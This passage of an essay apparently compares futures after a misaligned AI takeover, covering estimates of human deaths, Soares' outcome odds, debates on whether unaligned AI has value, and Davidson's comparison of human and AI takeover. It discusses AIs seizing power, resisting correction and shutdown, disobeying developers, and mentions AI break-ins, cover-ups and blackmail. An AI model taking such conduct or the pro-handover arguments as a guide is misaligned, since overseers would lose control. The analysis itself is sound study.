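An AI might also spare people because somebody else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt and Soares both think an AI might keep people, or scans of their brains, to trade with aliens it met later. Greenblatt also mentions "acausal trade", in which two parties who cannot communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. In Christiano's example, a civilization that had kept control of its own AIs could simulate an AI that wrongly believed it had defeated its makers, then reward it for treating them kindly. A real AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would have some reason to be kind. Greenblatt concedes that nearly everyone able to make these offers might have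 better uses for their resources, but he thinks it could be enough if a few were willing to make them.

Even an AI that genuinely cared about people might care too little to spare them. In the comments on Greenblatt's estimates, one reader imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it controls as a gain of 1,000. To this AI, 8 billion lives are worth as much as 8 million stars, so it would give up the whole solar system to save them. But the reachable universe contains about 4 billion galaxies, according to a figure Vladimir Nesov cites in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025). A billionth of that is four galaxies, and even a trillionth would be hundreds of millions of stars. If sparing people meant giving up that many stars, this AI would let them die. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether an AI with many goals sets aside a small share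 of its resources for each goal or devotes everything to whatever it values most per star.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt combines considerations like these into rough probabilities. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, and that they did not get it by making and keeping deals with people. He counts people as dead if an AI turns them into very different people without their informed consent, but not if they willingly become digital.

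He starts with industrial expansion, the first of three causes of death he considers. He thinks it is about 85 percent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20 percent likely that a small motive would not be enough. An AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, be racing other AIs for territory, or never get around to such a minor goal. This puts the chance that a small motive exists and is enough at 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 percent. He raises this a little because an AI might have a much stronger motive, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity.

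| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| The AI wants to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

Overall, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. If humanity avoids extinction, he expects about 35 percent of people to die anyway. The expected share of people who die is therefore

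0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half.

This result depends heavily on the 85 percent chance that AIs care even a little about people. The reader who proposed the example about stars would put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader argues that developers who had managed to give an AI real concern for people would probably also have prevented the takeover. At 15 percent, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough drops from about 70 percent to 12 percent, and most people would probably die. The reader's argument is less convincing if AIs can pick up some concern for people from human writing even when alignment work fails.

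Slight concern for humans would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. An AI that needed to kill people to win or stay in power would hold back only if it cared about them a great deal. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Taking a few extra days to protect people would make almost no difference to AIs as a group, but it could cause one AI to lose the war. Greenblatt adds that weaker AIs might kill more people than stronger ones, because they would have fewer ways to make sure they won. Gradual AI progress could therefore make a takeover less likely but more deadly.

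### Survival without power

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that if AI development continues on its current course, humanity will probably survive, and perhaps live very well, but will never control more than a tiny part of the universe. By "baseline" he means the outcome he expects, not a fixed point for ranking other outcomes.

Nesov's argument starts from the way people treat animals. People drive species to extinction when protecting them would take too many resources or be hard to coordinate, and farm animals suffer because people want something from them. Neither reason would apply to a technologically mature superintelligence, which would have no use for people and could protect them with almost none of its resources. The argument requires AIs to have at least minimal concern for people. Nesov compares this to the attitude people would probably take toward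 a civilization of intelligent octopuses. They wouldn't want it to die out if they could save it easily and safely. He thinks training on human writing might give AIs at least that much concern.

One reader answered with Yudkowsky's comparison to Arnault. Nesov replied that no billionaire could afford to solve every problem that costs a few dollars, but that humanity as a whole is an unusually conspicuous cause, and the AIs would have enough resources to save it. Another reader called the predicted outcome, disempowerment, very fragile, because slightly less concern would lead to extinction and slightly more would lead AIs to share power. But if human survival takes a billionth of the AIs' resources and a real share of power takes at least 1 percent, every level of concern in between leads to disempowerment, and the top of that range is ten million times the bottom.

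Nesov's prediction is less comforting for people now alive, because he allows that a stingy enough superintelligence could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He would say that humanity's future had survived, whereas Greenblatt would count everyone as dead. Even in better versions, no human could ever grow as capable as the ruling AIs, because a small amount of matter can support only so much computing. Humanity's small share would also limit how long people could live as the universe ran out of usable energy.

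### Why many people put the value near zero

If an AI gave humanity one galaxy and kept the rest, people would have far more than they have now, but only one part in 4 billion of what was available. Someone who judges the future by the total good in it will therefore care much less about whether people survive than about what the AI does with the other galaxies. Soares says he has spent little time on the details of what might happen to people because securing those resources matters so much more to him.

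People who put the value of this future near zero usually expect the AI to fill space with things like paperclips, which have no experiences and no worth. Zero here means the value of a universe that contains nothing good or bad, so this is a stronger claim than setting the baseline to zero for convenience. Defining zero this way gives meaning to a statement such as "an unaligned AI would capture 20 percent of the value".

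Critics sometimes call this view a prejudice in favor of humans, a charge Soares answered in a 2023 essay. Like Yudkowsky, he would welcome a future full of strange minds, but he doesn't expect AIs to create one. In one of his parables, humans meet a horde of spacefaring ants with a conscious queen and assume that all conscious beings must respect one another. The ants tell them that this is a human idea, and that the queen would gladly kill the humans for their resources if they were weaker. In another, an AI with very complicated goals kills everyone and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. No two puppets ever speak the same words, but neither the puppets nor the AI can feel anything.

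Soares uses the parables to challenge the hopes that consciousness will make an AI care about others and that complex goals will produce something worthwhile. He thinks that concern for every kind of mind is a human value, and that an AI will have it only if people find a way to put it there. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another supplement to the book, he and Yudkowsky write that they share the enthusiasts' hopes for AI but think that rushing to superintelligence would ruin those hopes. Soares says he means the parables to state his position, not to prove it. They show that a rich-looking future could be worthless, but not how likely that is.

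### Which AIs would make good successors

In a 2018 essay, Christiano examined the view, held by some people, that we should be happy for AIs to inherit the universe, whatever they choose to do with it. He thinks this view comes from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through space in pursuit of something like profit, and it is far from obvious that this would have any moral value. He thinks neither comparison is close enough to settle the question.

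He also warns against confusing an AI's right to decent treatment with its fitness to run the universe, since a conscious AI could deserve kindness and still have terrible plans. Companies will be able to design AIs that seem lovable, and people who object to giving them power might look heartless.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. On a scale with extinction at 0 and an aligned AI at 100, a good successor would have to be worth more than 90. He thinks some unaligned AIs would meet this standard. In his deliberately far-fetched example, developers run a computer simulation of evolution until it produces an intelligent civilization, then let its members out into the real world. The members would have acquired their values much as humans did. To avoid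 handing the universe to a selfish civilization, the developers would first test whether its members would make the same offer to somebody else. If all the civilizations that passed the test followed this policy, they would in effect swap worlds, and none of them would have to gamble on alignment.

A reader objected that any AI this good would be aligned. The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. The simulated civilization would pursue its own aims, so it would be misaligned in this sense, but not necessarily unfriendly.

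Christiano guessed that the value of what unaligned AIs do for their own reasons would make up for about 25 percent of the loss from failing to align them. He said more thought could change this estimate to zero or to more than 90 percent. He still strongly prefers an aligned AI, because people who keep control can take their time and hand it over later, but they probably couldn't regain control after losing it.

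The idea of a deliberate handover still has supporters. In a June 2026 essay in Forethought's newsletter, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues for leaving decisions to aligned AIs that reflect carefully on morality. One suggestion is a deal in which present human values govern the region around Earth while AIs use more distant places to create as much value as possible. This would satisfy people who mainly want a good life nearby, but it would give up some of the flexibility Christiano wants to keep, since nobody could easily recall AIs from distant galaxies.

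### How much value might remain

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that unaligned AIs might produce about as much value as aligned ones. He considers the question from the point of view of a total utilitarian, who wants the universe to contain as much well-being as possible, no matter whose it is. On this view, it is not bad in itself for an AI to have preferences that humans don't share, but it would be bad if unaligned AIs were less likely than aligned ones to be conscious or to create conscious beings. Barnett finds no strong reason to believe either.

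Barnett points out that many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both, it is probably not rare, and sophisticated AIs may have it whether or not anyone aligns them. Even a paperclip maximizer could enjoy making paperclips, much as some people enjoy owning an expensive watch. Barnett also expects aligned and unaligned AIs to learn from similar human data, so both would share many human ideas about what is valuable. He concludes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that unaligned AIs would deserve life and liberty about as much as people do. Christiano could accept that conclusion and still not want unaligned AIs to run the universe.

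A reader of the essay explained why many people would not find the octopuses persuasive. The standard argument treats intelligence as skill at hitting targets. On that view, consciousness, joy and friendship are not part of intelligence, so developers could build an intelligent machine that has none of them.

Barnett argues that AIs could easily be more utilitarian than humans about creating conscious beings. Few people are total utilitarians. Most would spend new wealth on themselves and their families, and many would rather preserve a forest than replace it with computers that run happy minds. AIs might also be far more numerous than the small human population that would otherwise own everything.

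Greenblatt disagreed with Barnett because he expects nearly all value to come from resources that somebody deliberately spends on creating good lives, and very little to arise as a by-product of ordinary economic activity. A computer designed to run the best possible experiences could contain far more value than one that manages a factory. Even if only a tenth of people wanted to spend their wealth this way, they might end up with most of the computing power, because the others might prefer to compete for status goods such as land on Earth.

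Suppose, for illustration, that people put 1 percent of their resources into deliberately creating good lives, which yields 1,000 units of value per unit of resources, and the other 99 percent into ordinary activity, which yields 1. The average is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 11, and over 90 percent of it comes from the resources put into good lives. Now suppose an unaligned AI divides its resources the same way, but what it considers good lives are worth only a hundredth as much by human standards. The average falls to 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1, or about 1.1, a tenth of the human figure. Greenblatt thinks a hundredfold gap could easily arise between two agents who were both trying to create good experiences.

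Barnett questioned why altruistic spending should count for so much more than selfish spending, arguing that an AI that makes itself extremely happy adds as much happiness as one that creates another extremely happy AI. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings have little reason to create many others, so there would be far fewer happy minds. Barnett also asked why humans would be more likely than AIs to be altruistic. Greenblatt replied that he expects thoughtful humans to reach views fairly close to his own after long reflection, whereas training may leave AIs with odd and specific values. The evidence does not yet show whether he is right about training.

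Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offered a simple model in the comments on Barnett's essay to show why people should expect their own values to do better under human control. There are a million possible value systems that fit broad human ideas about morality. Humans hold 1,000 of them, including Shah's, and give them equal weight, so Shah's values get one thousandth of the total. An unaligned AI holds some number S of the million, chosen at random. The expected weight of Shah's values is then

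(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000

whatever S is, so human control is a thousand times better for them. Barnett objected that future generations of humans will have different values too, and that utilitarianism did not really exist as a movement 500 years ago. Shah said that large changes of that sort would worry him as well, but that he expects to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs. The model probably overstates the difference, because an AI that learns from human writing is more likely to pick up common human values than rare ones.

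In another discussion, Greenblatt said that unaligned AIs that took over might capture 10 to 30 percent of the value, and Barnett ranked four possible futures.

| Future | Value to Barnett |
|---|---|
| Aligned AI, built tomorrow | 100 |
| Aligned AI, built in 100 years | 50 |
| Unaligned AI, built in 100 years | 25 |
| Unaligned AI, built tomorrow | 15 |

Both meant these as rough guesses, and Barnett said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers. Greenblatt said their disagreement might be quite small. But the figures are not directly comparable, because Greenblatt's is for AIs that have seized power, while Barnett's is for unaligned AIs in general, most of which he expects to trade and obey the law. Barnett's table also doesn't follow total utilitarianism. He explained the drop from 100 to 50 by saying that he cares about the people who exist now, along with their relationships,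 communities and values, and that much of this will be gone in a century.

Neither of them values the unaligned future at zero, but both think most of the value would be lost. If such a future keeps 20 percent of the value of success, achieving success instead is worth 80 percent as much as it would be if the unaligned future were worthless. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about how likely the outcome is.

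Valuing such a future above zero also assumes that the good in it would outweigh the bad. Another of Barnett's readers worried about what AIs would experience while they worked. Pain might be a crude way to motivate a very intelligent mind, but fear and stress could still be useful, and an AI that was indifferent to suffering would have no reason to avoid using them. A future with enormous numbers of frightened workers would be worse than one with only paperclips. An AI with almost the right goals might also cause suffering by mistake.

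### Counting only people now alive

Total utilitarianism is one of three moral views that Barnett compares. Another counts only people who are alive now or will be soon. On this view, what an AI does with distant galaxies hardly matters, and almost everything depends on whether those people survive and how well they live. The two views can rank the same futures in opposite orders.

| What the AI does | Counting only people now alive | Counting all well-being |
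|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone and fills space with machinery | Terrible | Close to zero |
| Lets people live well on a small share and fills space with machinery | Possibly very good | Close to zero |
| Kills everyone and fills space with happy minds | Terrible | Possibly very good |

Nesov's future belongs in the second row. To a total utilitarian, it is almost as bad as extinction because humanity gets such a small share of the universe. But people now alive could not use 4 billion galaxies. If AIs gave them good health, long lives and safety, they might be better off than they are today, though some would still mind having lost control of their future. Greenblatt's estimate that about half of humanity would die therefore matters much more to someone who judges the outcome by its effect on people now alive than to a total utilitarian.

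Barnett adds that everyone now alive will die within several decades unless medicine finds a way to prevent aging. He thinks AI killing all humans would be a tragedy, but not one far worse than the same people dying gradually of old age. Advanced AI might also prevent many of those deaths and make people much richer, so he thinks people now alive might reasonably accept a substantial risk for these benefits.

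He relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which the answer depends on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, every doubling of consumption helps by the same amount, without limit. People in the model may then accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction for a large enough increase in consumption. With a more cautious assumption, well-being takes a form such as

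u(c) = 1 − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of its present level. A tenfold increase then raises well-being from 0 to 0.9, and no increase, however large, could raise it above 1. People in this version accept much less risk in exchange for wealth. They may still accept a large risk if AI would also help them live much longer, because a longer life makes up directly for a chance of early death.

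The remaining view Barnett considers values the survival of the human species for its own sake. Someone who holds it could be fairly satisfied if a superintelligence let everyone die and later recreated humanity from stored genetic data, as Nesov imagines. For someone who counts only people now alive, that future would be no better than extinction. Barnett rejects the species view because it rules out in advance that a civilization of AIs could be equally valuable. He suggests that people who want humanity to survive ask themselves whether they care about the species, its individual members, or the happiness they expect it to produce.

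## Comparing unfriendly AI with success, extinction and no superintelligence

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares compared the unfriendly AI future with three others: success with AI, a humanity that never builds superintelligence, and a universe run by aliens. His colleague Rob Bensinger, who expanded the essay from Soares's draft, asked him how likely each future was to turn out wonderful, mediocre or terrible. His answers are the fullest published ranking of this kind. Soares calls his probabilities off the cuff and expects some to be inconsistent, but thinks they are more informative than words like "unlikely".

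### Soares's classes and odds

Soares considers the whole reachable universe, meaning everything a civilization from Earth could get to before the expansion of space or a well-defended alien border stopped it. He sorts outcomes into seven classes.

| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | Achieves at least 95 percent of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid civilizations of ordinary humans |
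| Pretty Good | Is worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Is worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | Has the same range of value, but little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Is worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | Is about as bad as physically possible |

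A universe full of paperclips is Unconscious Meh.

In Soares's first scenario, people solve alignment and direct a superintelligence toward what they would ideally want. In the second, humans never develop advanced AI or any other way of greatly raising their intelligence. He finds this so unrealistic that he asks readers to imagine a simulation whose operators keep blocking the technology. In the third, a random alien species that has aligned its own AI arrives tomorrow and takes over. In the fourth, humans build a misaligned superintelligence.

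He puts nearly all of the probability for the first scenario on Strong Utopia. The table below gives his odds for the other scenarios, with a column for a version of the second scenario in which no aliens interfere. If a class has odds of 5 in a column that totals 33, its probability is about 15 percent. "~0" means more than zero but less than 0.5 percent.

| Class | Humans never build it | Same, without aliens | Aliens with aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
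|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 1 | 10 | 1 | ~0 |
| Weak Utopia | 5 | 50 | 1 | ~0 |
| Pretty Good | 7 | 2 | 40 | ~0 |
| Conscious Meh | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Unconscious Meh | 14 | 5 | 25 | 9 |
| Weak Dystopia | 1 | 1 | 5 | ~0 |
| Strong Dystopia | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

The first column is a mixture of the other three. Soares thinks that humans without superintelligence would have only a 20 percent chance of keeping control of their part of the universe. He gives a 50 percent chance that evolved aliens would eventually take it, and a 30 percent chance that an unfriendly AI built by aliens would. The probability of Unconscious Meh, for example, is roughly

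0.2 × 7% + 0.5 × 27% + 0.3 × 90% ≈ 42%

and most of that comes from the aliens' AI. In Soares's view, a humanity that gave up superintelligence for good could still lose the stars to somebody else's paperclip maximizer.

### Why he ranks success above never building it

Soares's first reason is that deciding what the future should look like is difficult, and people would do it better with help from a much more capable mind. He allows that the AI might set up some guardrails and leave most choices to people.

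He gives humans on their own about an 82 percent chance of reaching at least Weak Utopia if nobody interferes, because they could do slowly much of what a superintelligence would do quickly. The estimate depends on whether dissatisfied groups can always leave and try a different way of living. Without that freedom, he sees a large chance that humanity would get stuck in a bad political order.

The larger reason for the low ranking is aliens. Soares's argument, which draws heavily on the economist Robin Hanson, starts from humans' apparently early arrival, perhaps within a billion years of when life first became feasible. If intelligent life is very rare, a species like ours could have appeared at any time in the long period when the universe can support life. If it is common, expansionist civilizations will eventually take all the available resources, so new species can appear only before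 then. Soares therefore treats our early arrival as weak to moderate evidence that aliens are common, though probably more than 100 million light-years away.

A reader objected that humans would have hundreds of millions of years to prepare, so they could raise their intelligence a little in each generation and reach the limits of technology long before they met anyone. A defender of the essay replied that those limits are lower for human minds than for a mind the size of Jupiter, and that even with equal fleets, a superintelligence that could steer every craft at once would beat human pilots.

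That reply works within Soares's scenario, which rules out large increases in human intelligence as well as advanced AI. A real ban on superintelligent AI could still allow people to slowly improve their own minds. They might then defend themselves much better than Soares's unimproved humans, so his odds are probably too pessimistic for that future.

The ranking also concerns never building superintelligence, which is very different from building it later. The same reader suggested that a 500-year pause would lose only a tiny share of the reachable universe, and the defender agreed. If each year of delay loses a billionth of it, 500 years would lose one part in 2 million. Soares supports delay until people can solve alignment. *The Problem* (2024), from MIRI, the institute he leads, reports that the institute's research scientists believe smarter-than-human AI built this decade would result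 in an unprecedented catastrophe. Someone can therefore rank aligned superintelligence first and still want everyone to stop building superintelligence for now.

### Why he ranks humans above aliens, and aliens above AI

Soares expects most alien futures to be better than nothing but far worse than human ones. Evolution would have given aliens goals connected to survival and reproduction, as it did humans, but those goals could be very different from ours. Humans care about strangers partly because their ancestors needed allies outside the family and couldn't calculate the exact payoff of every favor. Evolution then had too little time to narrow that concern. A species with a different history might care only about its relatives.

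Many aliens might also lack consciousness. Soares gives odds of 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many, rather than few, advanced alien species are conscious. To show that powerful planning doesn't require conscious experience, he imagines a time machine that takes random actions and resets the world unless the result is a universe full of paperclips. The one history that remains would look brilliantly planned, although the machine never thinks or feels anything.

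He thinks humans might, on reflection, value the history and culture of a species of living crystals even if the crystals felt nothing, so he doesn't conclude that a universe of unconscious aliens would be worthless. Sharing more values with humans also may not make aliens safer, because a species that cares about conscious experience can create far better futures than a paperclip maximizer, but also far worse ones. This is why he puts the chance of Weak Dystopia at 5 percent for aliens and almost zero for misaligned AI.

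Soares ranks misaligned AI below aliens because developers train AI for whatever makes it capable fastest, rather than through a process like evolution. He expects the goals that result from this training to overlap less with human goals than aliens' goals would. He also thinks human consciousness depends on an odd shortcut in how brains evolved to represent themselves, and that AI training would be unlikely to repeat it. He is about 90 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 superintelligences made at random would be conscious.

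This is the least secure step in the ranking. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which aliens would not have. If Amodei is right that models pick up humanlike motivations from it, a misaligned AI might resemble humans more than a random alien would. Soares can answer that knowing about human values is different from sharing them, but that is also true for aliens, and they would not have learned about human values by evolving on another planet.

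### Turning the odds into expected values

Soares doesn't assign a value to each class, so calculating expected values requires some assumptions that are not his. Suppose an empty universe is worth 0 and Strong Utopia is worth 1. Let Weak Utopia be worth 0.5, Pretty Good 0.01, both Meh classes 0 and Weak Dystopia −0.01, and leave out Strong Dystopia for now. For humans who never build superintelligence, the expected value is

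(1 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.01 − 1 × 0.01) / 33 ≈ 0.11

The second column of results below raises the value of Pretty Good from 0.01 to 0.1.

| Future | Pretty Good = 0.01 | Pretty Good = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned superintelligence | About 1 | About 1 |
| Humans never build it, without aliens | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Humans never build it | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Aliens with aligned AI | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Misaligned AI | 0 | 0 |

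The order stays the same, but the gaps change. With the lower value, humans without superintelligence score more than five times as high as aliens, but with the higher value they score only about twice as high. Aliens have a better chance of reaching at least Pretty Good, at 46 percent against 39 percent, but score lower because they so rarely reach either kind of utopia. The two futures change places only if Pretty Good is worth more than about 0.4, nearly as much as Weak Utopia. Someone might value it that highly if they think an ordinary happy life is close to half as good as a life could be.

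Aliens affect the result far more than the value of Pretty Good does. If aliens are left out, never building superintelligence is worth the same as a gamble with a 48 percent chance of success and a 52 percent chance of unfriendly AI. If they are included, the equivalent gamble has an 11 percent chance of success. If humans had a 50 percent chance of keeping control, rather than 20 percent, the score would be about 0.25. Whether never building superintelligence looks like a respectable alternative or a poor one therefore depends mostly on a speculative argument about civilizations hundreds of millions of light-years away.

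The calculation also shows that Soares's odds don't match his words. He writes that giving up superintelligence would make the future "orders of magnitude worse" than using an aligned one, but he gives humans in that future a 1-in-33 chance of Strong Utopia. That chance alone adds about 0.03 to the expected value, so unless the dystopias are bad enough to cancel it, the average future without superintelligence is worth at least a thirtieth as much as success. His words fit the median outcome, Conscious Meh, better than they fit the average.

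Strong Dystopia could change the scores even at a very low probability. Soares reserves this class for futures in which something actively works against human values, and gives it less than 0.5 percent in every scenario. If its probability is 0.4 percent and its value is −5, meaning the worst possible future is five times as bad as the best one is good, it lowers each score by 0.02. That eliminates the value of the alien future and makes misaligned AI slightly worse than an empty universe, but the order of the scores stays the same.

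A more serious threat to the order comes from giving misaligned AI some value of its own. Greenblatt's guess of 10 to 30 percent of the value of success would put it at about 0.2, above the 0.11 for humans who never build superintelligence. People who accept that guess may also want to raise their opinion of aliens and the AIs that aliens build. If all of these are worth 0.2, never building superintelligence scores

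0.2 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.26

which puts it ahead again. The order reverses only for someone who thinks that an unfriendly AI from Earth would be much better than whatever else might take over, perhaps because it had learned from human writing.

### Extinction by war or disease

If a war or an engineered disease killed everyone, another intelligent species might eventually evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and put the universe's resources to good use. An unfriendly AI that expanded through space would take those resources first. This is the main reason to think it could be worse than extinction from another cause, even though neither leaves any humans.

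To compare the two, let u be the value of what the AI does with the universe, q the chance that somebody else would otherwise have used the same resources, and a the average value of what they would have done. Ignoring any difference in how people die, unfriendly AI is worse than extinction if

u < q × a

In the first set of values above, u is 0, and a is about 0.02 if the newcomers are aliens with aligned AI. If q is 50 percent, extinction is better by only 0.01. The difference would be smaller if some of the newcomers were unfriendly AIs. Soares guesses that about a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves by building one.

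Aliens would not necessarily make up for the loss of humanity, either. Soares thinks that if the nearest aliens are 500 million light-years away, human extinction would waste the fuel of the stars within about that distance of Earth. He also wants humans and aliens to meet, because he thinks they would make the future better together than either could alone. Extinction and unfriendly AI would both prevent that meeting.

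In a 2024 discussion, Greenblatt ranked unfriendly AI between two versions of extinction. He thought it would probably be somewhat worse than Earth producing no spacefaring civilization, because aliens might use the resources instead. But he thought it would be considerably better than nobody ever making much use of other galaxies. In the formula, q is zero in the second case, so any positive u makes the AI future better.

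These two judgments are consistent only if Greenblatt values the alternatives fairly highly. If u is 0.2 and q is 50 percent, aliens would have to be worth more than 0.4 on average for extinction to be better than an unfriendly AI, which is about 20 times the score that Soares's odds give them. Two people can therefore agree that an unfriendly AI would be somewhat worse than extinction, one because they think the AI's future would be worthless and the other because they think it would be worth something but aliens would do better.

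Greenblatt attributed perhaps half the value of the AI's future to the AI itself and the other half to acausal trade. If some of the distant civilizations it traded with had good values, the AI would put part of its universe to good use even if it didn't care about doing good for its own sake.

Another participant thought the expected value was more likely to be negative. He gave some weight to moral views that focus on suffering, and worried that an unfriendly AI would compete with better civilizations to manipulate vulnerable AIs elsewhere. Greenblatt doubted that extortion would affect more than 5 percent of the resources that matter, and guessed that trade might add about 10 percent to their value. He said he was wildly uncertain about both figures. If the participant's objection is right, u is below zero and extinction is better than unfriendly AI even if no aliens exist.

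The comparison changes for someone who counts only people now alive. Extinction from war or disease would kill all of them, whereas Greenblatt expects a takeover by misaligned AIs to kill about half. On this view, unfriendly AI is better than extinction on average, unless the survivors' lives would be very bad. What aliens might do in 500 million years doesn't matter, and neither does most of Soares's case against giving up superintelligence. Never building superintelligence would leave people with roughly the lives they now expect, which is better than an even chance of being killed by AI but may be worse than the long lives an aligned superintelligence could offer.

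In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt says he doesn't think the number of deaths from an AI takeover should much affect what most people do about AI. He expects a takeover to make the future much less good even if humanity survives.

### Preferring never to build it

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote on November 30, 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its own future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They added that every leading AI developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

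Soares also ranks a future without superintelligence above one in which a misaligned AI takes control, and by a large margin if nobody else interferes. But Altman and Brockman's statement covers aligned AIs too. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Taken literally, their statement means they would rather have no superintelligence than an aligned one that people could not overrule. Soares defines his best scenario by the AI's aims, and his definition does not require that people be able to stop it.

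One reason to insist on control is that developers might be wrong about whether an AI is aligned. With the values used above, that risk alone does not justify never building one. If developers were right 90 percent of the time and the outcome were worth nothing when they were wrong, building an AI would have an expected value of 0.9, compared with 0.48 for never building one, even if humans were left alone. Someone who still preferred never to build one would have to think that control is an important good in itself, or that a world without superintelligence would be far better than Soares's odds imply. People who value self-government for its own sake may well think so, and they might not consider a future that an AI ran perfectly on their behalf a Strong Utopia.

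Giving up superintelligence would not guarantee that humanity stays in control in the long run either. If Soares is right about aliens, humanity would probably lose control eventually, although perhaps not for hundreds of millions of years.

The statement ranks two futures, and Altman and Brockman are not proposing to stop building smarter AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post containing the statement, also calls it "imperative" to continue. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and to loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. This would be a fifth future that Soares did not rate, in which superintelligence exists but people can still monitor and restrain it. If the limits held, this future could bring many of the benefits of his first scenario without the same risk of his fourth. According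 to Constantin, the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

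## Comparing unfriendly AI with human takeover, gradual loss of control and near misses

Keeping AI under human control would prevent the usual unfriendly AI future, but the outcome would still depend on which humans had control and what they did with it. A dictator with obedient AIs might treat people worse than a paperclip maximizer would. People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. An AI with almost the right goals might cause more suffering than one whose goals have nothing to do with people.

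### When a person takes over

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans toward thinking that it would be less bad for an AI to take over the world than for a person or small group to do so with the help of AI. He offers the essay as a rough note.

Davidson expects AIs to be nicer than people on average. He thinks people fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas the AIs of early 2025 were kind, cooperative and open-minded. Evolution favored ancestors who were selfish when they could get away with it, and selfishness still often pays, because nobody can watch a person all the time or read their thoughts. Developers can monitor an AI throughout its training and try to reward only good behavior. Davidson accepts that developers will sometimes reward bad behavior by mistake, but he argues that no human has ever been rewarded for kindness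 as much as AIs are.

The fair comparison, however, is between the people and the AIs that would seize power, since the average person or AI would not. Both groups are probably worse than average. Davidson thinks this correction should lower our view of AIs more than our view of humans, because AIs' values are much more uncertain. Most people want familiar things such as love, friendship and games, but an AI might want almost anything.

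Because AIs' values are more widely spread than humans', AIs can have better values on average while those that seize power still have worse values than the humans who would. Suppose, on a made-up scale, that 0 stands for the worst values and 100 for the best. AIs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and humans from 30 to 50, so the average AI scores 50 and the average human 40. If everyone below 35 would seize power given the chance, the AIs that do so average 17.5 and the humans average 32.5.

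Davidson suspects that human values vary more than this. People who seize power are especially likely to have dark triad traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). If human scores run from 0 to 80, the average human still scores 40, but those who score below 35 now average 17.5, the same as the AIs.

He also thinks a single scale of this kind is misleading. An AI that cared deeply about human welfare might take over to promote it, so whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts limits on how it pursues its goals. Developers try to give AIs good values and to make them "corrigible", meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown. A takeover would prove that the obedience training had failed, but would be only moderate evidence that the values training had failed too. Corrigibility might be hard to achieve for reasons of its own, since a capable agent usually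 has reason to resist interference. If obedience and values were unrelated, the AIs that took over would still average 50 on the scale. An AI with good values that disobeyed its makers would be misaligned but might not be unfriendly.

A human with total power might torture people out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with alien goals would have no reason to do. A human might also handle threats or agreements between powerful parties badly, although Davidson notes that a human who followed an AI's advice could do as well as the AI. On the other hand, many cruel people are cruel because it helps them get ahead, so a dictator with nothing left to gain might behave better.

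### Doubts about the comparison

Davidson's main doubt about his own argument concerned future training. The AIs he admired owed their personalities largely to training that rewarded them for being helpful, harmless and honest. He expected later AIs to spend much more of their training on programming, games and AI research, with success checked by a program. An AI trained this way might care about steady progress, tidy code and finishing on time. If it took over, it might fill much of the future with activity that people would consider worthless. Davidson still expected some kindness to survive, and thought such AIs would also create a lot of value. He suggested training programming agents in simulated companies, where developers could also judge how they treat colleagues and customers.

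Events since then have made these doubts more credible. The break-ins and attempted cover-ups of 2026 are hard to reconcile with Davidson's description of AIs as "really nice and ethical", although Anthropic's work on blackmail suggests that developers can strengthen an AI's good traits.

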